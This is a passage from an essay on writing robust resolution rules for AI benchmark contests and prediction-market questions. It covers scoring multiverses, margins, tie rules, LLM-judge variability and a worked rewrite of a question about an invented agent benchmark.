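Counting every version equally gives more weight to whichever choice has more options on the list, so four wins out of eight do not mean there is a 50% chance that GPT-4.1 mini is better. If Yorke had also tried a third format, with brief reasoning, and it had behaved like full reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini would have won eight versions out of twelve, or 67%, although nobody would have learned anything new about either model.

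Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe this as an "illusion of probability". The versions aren't equally likely to be right, and they share data, so their results aren't independent. It is more informative to say that GPT-4.1 mini wins when the judge reasons first and roughly ties when it doesn't.

A stricter approach is to call a verdict firm only if every reasonable version of the rules gives the same verdict. A single faulty version can then block any conclusion, so it's important to remove faulty versions first. In Gringras' study, a simple program that detects refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Including it as another reasonable way to score the answers would have made the results look far more uncertain than they were.

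People can also disagree about what belongs on the list. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same data about teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other focused on girls and social media and found a substantial negative link. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* proposes collecting the options from many people, so that no single team can leave out the inconvenient ones. Similarly, the two sides of a bet could each add options before the outcome is known.

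### Repairs and what they cost

A single check time makes the verdict depend on one reading. In Alpha Arena, checking three days earlier would have changed the winner. An average over the last seven days is steadier, because moving the window by one day replaces only one of the seven readings. But an average account value isn't money that anyone can withdraw, and a model that takes the lead two days before the deadline would probably lose. An average also does little to reduce sampling error on a leaderboard like Arena's, because Monday's and Tuesday's scores come from mostly the same votes.

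Saving a copy of the leaderboard at the check time would have prevented the conflicting reports about who came third to sixth in Alpha Arena. A saved copy also preserves any mistakes, so the rules need a short period for corrections. A longer period catches more errors but delays payment. The rules should be saved too. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) points out that a Polymarket market's title isn't its governing rule and that later clarifications can matter, so it tracks each version of the rules.

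A fallback source allows a question to be resolved if the first source disappears, but it may measure something else. If Arena stopped publishing its table with style control off, the table with style control on would be an obvious replacement, but it could have a different model in first place. The safest fallback is another copy of the same data. If there isn't one, it may be better to annul the question than to resolve it using a different measure.

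Unrounded scores prevent accidental ties, but they turn a lead of 0.01 points into a win, which is a poor tradeoff if the scores are uncertain by five points. Allowing shared wins avoids this, but the payment system has to support them. In 2024, the chess players Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the World Blitz Championship title. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that Polymarket's system could mark only one outcome as true. Paying 50 cents per share on each player would have been fairer, although someone who had bought Carlsen shares at 60 cents would have lost money despite predicting correctly.

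The rules have to define who shares first place when scores are too close to call. A may be too close to B to call, and B too close to C, while A is still clearly ahead of C. Arena's overlapping rank spreads have the same problem. Comparing every entrant directly with the top scorer avoids it.

Trial runs can show which of these repairs are worthwhile. The writer of a monthly contract could apply a draft to the past 24 months and count how often each clause changes the winner or leaves a month without one. The test must use the data as they stood at the time, which requires the same look-ahead checks as a trading backtest. A writer who knows the past winners may keep adjusting the draft until a favorite does well. Past months won't include every odd case, so some test cases have to be invented.

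Someone has to decide the cases that nobody foresaw. On Polymarket, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), a proposed outcome becomes final unless someone challenges it, and a challenge can lead to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. A vote avoids dependence on one person, but large holders can influence the result. A named judge is quicker and more accountable, but easier to pressure. Under its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the CFTC would consider whether a small group can control an outcome and whether the criteria are clear and publicly verifiable. A judge should therefore have no stake in the outcome and should decide only what the written rules leave open.

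An AI judge needs equally exact rules. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models as judges and found that switching models could change leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, even though design choices rarely affected accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that dropping a few comparisons could overturn rankings based on AI judges about as easily as rankings based on crowds of human voters.

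When two measures answer different questions, the best repair is often to ask both. Gringras tested whether models avoid simply agreeing with a user's stated opinion:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 57.1% | 42.1% |
| Written answers | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Average | 58.55% | 58.55% |

Each model leads by 15 points in one of the two formats, and the average hides this. This isn't strictly a reversal, because the models gave new answers in the second format and those answers were scored differently. Asking a separate question for each format would keep the information, but each company could then advertise the one it won. In a betting market, a second question also divides the traders' money, which can make both prices less reliable.

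### A margin has edges too

A minimum margin keeps tiny differences from deciding a verdict. Gringras also tested Gemini 3 Pro in a set-up that lets it use simple tools. Its safety score fell by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and rose by 0.6 points if they were left out. Gringras had chosen a two-point margin in advance for averages across models. If the same margin were applied to Gemini, both differences would be too small to matter, so the verdict would not depend on how unreadable answers were handled.

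A two-point margin replaces the threshold at zero with two others, at +2 and −2. Suppose agents A and B each attempt 1,000 tasks. If A leads by 19 tasks, or 1.9 points, the result is too close to call. If A leads by 21 tasks, or 2.1 points, A wins, so a difference of two tasks can still change the verdict.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how far apart the agents really are. Suppose the measured lead has a standard error of one point, and someone runs the whole comparison twice. This is the chance that both runs give the same verdict:

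| A's real lead | No margin | Two-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 91% |
| 1 point | 73% | 73% |
| 2 points | 96% | 50% |
| 3 points | over 99% | 73% |
| 4 points | over 99% | 96% |

The margin makes the verdict much more repeatable if the agents are equal, but less repeatable if A is really two or three points better. It does make the disagreements milder. With equal agents, the two runs name opposite winners half the time without the margin and about once in a thousand cases with it. Almost all the other disagreements with the margin are between a win and "too close to call".

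One reply to the problem of edges is to make the payment gradual. If $d$ is A's lead in points, a contract on A could pay

$$\text{payout} = \frac12 + \frac d8 \quad\text{dollars, for } -4 \le d \le 4,$$

with nothing below that range and a full dollar above it. A lead of 1.9 points pays about 74 cents and a lead of 2.1 pays about 76. Under a two-point margin with ties split evenly, the same leads would pay 50 cents and a dollar.

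Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* describes a contract that pays according to the share of days in January on which New York gets at least an inch of snow. If seven of the 31 days qualify, the buyer gets 23 cents and the seller gets 77. The drawback of gradual payments is that every small correction changes what people receive. Under a margin, it is pointless to dispute whether A leads by 6.0 or 6.2 points, or by 0.5 or 0.7, but gradual payments give traders a reason to argue over 0.5 or 0.7.

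Legal duties can also increase in steps. A law could require a developer to notify the regulator at one level of training compute, test for dangerous abilities at three times that level, and pay for an outside audit at ten times. A small counting error would then add or remove one duty instead of all of them. But people could dispute three thresholds instead of one, and some decisions, such as whether a company may release a model, are hard to split into steps.

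Another reply is to base the margin on measured noise. If the standard error is one point, two equal agents will differ by more than a two-point margin about 5% of the time, producing a false winner. If the standard error is two points, this happens 32% of the time. Setting the margin at twice the standard error keeps the rate near 5% in both cases. There is still a sharp cutoff, but its position now has a justification. A very large test would make this margin tiny, so the rules also need a minimum difference that matters in practice, as in Huang's procedure.

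In Yorke's tests, a margin based only on reruns would have missed the largest source of disagreement, the output format. Rerunning the default judge without changing anything moved the overall score by only about a point, while changing the output format moved it by about four. Even so, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome when the judge was rerun, and GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in three identical runs.

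In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four AI judges compare ten models, running each judge ten times. The main judge produced much the same ranking every time. But when Ayyagari accounted for the limited number of prompts, four to six of the nine pairs of neighbors in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. Rerunning the judge doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because a different set of prompts might have favored different models. The choice of judge also mattered, since 12 of the 15 orderings that Ayyagari expected in advance held in every run of the main judge, but only eight held for all the judges. Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times more after the first run, reporting results from more than one judge, and listing which neighboring models are statistically indistinguishable.

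### When robustness conflicts with other aims

Exact rules are easier to apply but also easier to game. A developer who knows the tasks can train on them, and one who knows the check time can release a model just before it. Keeping the tasks secret reduces the risk of training on them, but outsiders can't check whether the organizer changed them. One compromise is to publish a digital fingerprint of the files before the test and the files themselves afterwards, so anyone can confirm that they match. Choosing the check time at random would make it harder to time a release, although a trader could lose because of which time was drawn.

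People who read only the title miss the clauses added to the rules and may misunderstand the question, as with Polymarket's contract on an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. If a clause often changes the verdict in trial runs, its content belongs in the title.

People need to know their legal duties before they act, which is a reason to keep a crude compute threshold even if a verdict based on dozens of tests and scoring methods would identify dangerous models better.

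Some decisions also need a winner even when the scores are too close to call. A company that can afford only one agent can choose the cheaper of the tied agents or draw lots, rather than treat a lead of 0.2 points as decisive. The tie-breaking rule should be published before the scores.

### Rewriting a "best agent" question

Suppose a forecasting site wants to ask about DeskTasks, an invented benchmark of 1,000 office tasks. A weak version might be:

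*Which company will have the best AI agent in June 2027, according to DeskTasks?*

The leader could change during June, a company could enter ten agents, and one agent could lead on single attempts while another leads on the best of five. A stronger version is:

*Which company's agent will complete the largest share of attempts in the June 2027 DeskTasks test?*

| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| Each company enters one agent by May 25 and names its model, software and settings. | Ten entries would give a company ten chances at a lucky score. |
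| The organizer tests every agent from June 1 to 14, with five attempts per task and a limit of $5 per attempt. The score is the share of all 5,000 attempts that succeed. | Repeats reduce noise. Taking the average shows what a user can expect from one attempt, while taking the best of five would favor erratic agents. |
| An attempt without a submission fails. The organizer can remove broken tasks only before testing, and only for everyone. | An agent shouldn't gain by giving up, and companies shouldn't choose which tasks count after seeing their results. |
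| The same automatic tests grade every agent. The organizer publishes a fingerprint of all tasks and tests on June 1, and the files on June 21. | Companies can't train on the files beforehand, and outsiders can check that they didn't change. |
| An agent wins alone if its unrounded score leads every other score by at least two points and by at least twice the standard error of the difference. | The first condition excludes leads too small to matter, and the second excludes leads that are probably noise. |
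| Otherwise, the top scorer shares the win equally with every agent it doesn't beat by that much. | Traders get paid even if there is no clear winner, and comparing everyone with the top scorer prevents chains of ties. |
| The organizer saves the scores and logs at noon UTC on June 21 and accepts corrections until June 28. | Everyone uses the same record, and there is time to fix mistakes. |
| If there are no scores by July 15, the site annuls the question and returns the stakes. | Another benchmark would answer a different question. |
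| A named judge with no bet and no ties to an entrant decides anything these clauses leave open, and publishes the reasons. | The judge can handle surprises but can't override the rules that traders relied on. |

The standard error has to come from differences between tasks, because five attempts at the same task aren't independent. Averaging over a time window is unnecessary, because the score comes from one test and doesn't change from day to day.

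Suppose agent A scores 71.3%, B 69.4% and C 67.8%, and the standard error of each difference is 0.9 points. A leads B by only 1.9 points, so they share the win. A leads C by 3.5 points, so C gets nothing. If B had scored 69.2%, A would have won alone. A change of 0.2 points can therefore still alter the result, and if that is too abrupt, a site could offer a contract that pays according to A's lead.

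Before opening the question, its writer should apply the clauses to earlier DeskTasks results, once as written and once with each type of office task weighted equally. If the winner often differs between the two, the site could ask a second question with equal weights. The new title leaves out the word "best" because an agent that wins at office tasks may still be a poor choice for a company that needs help with software.
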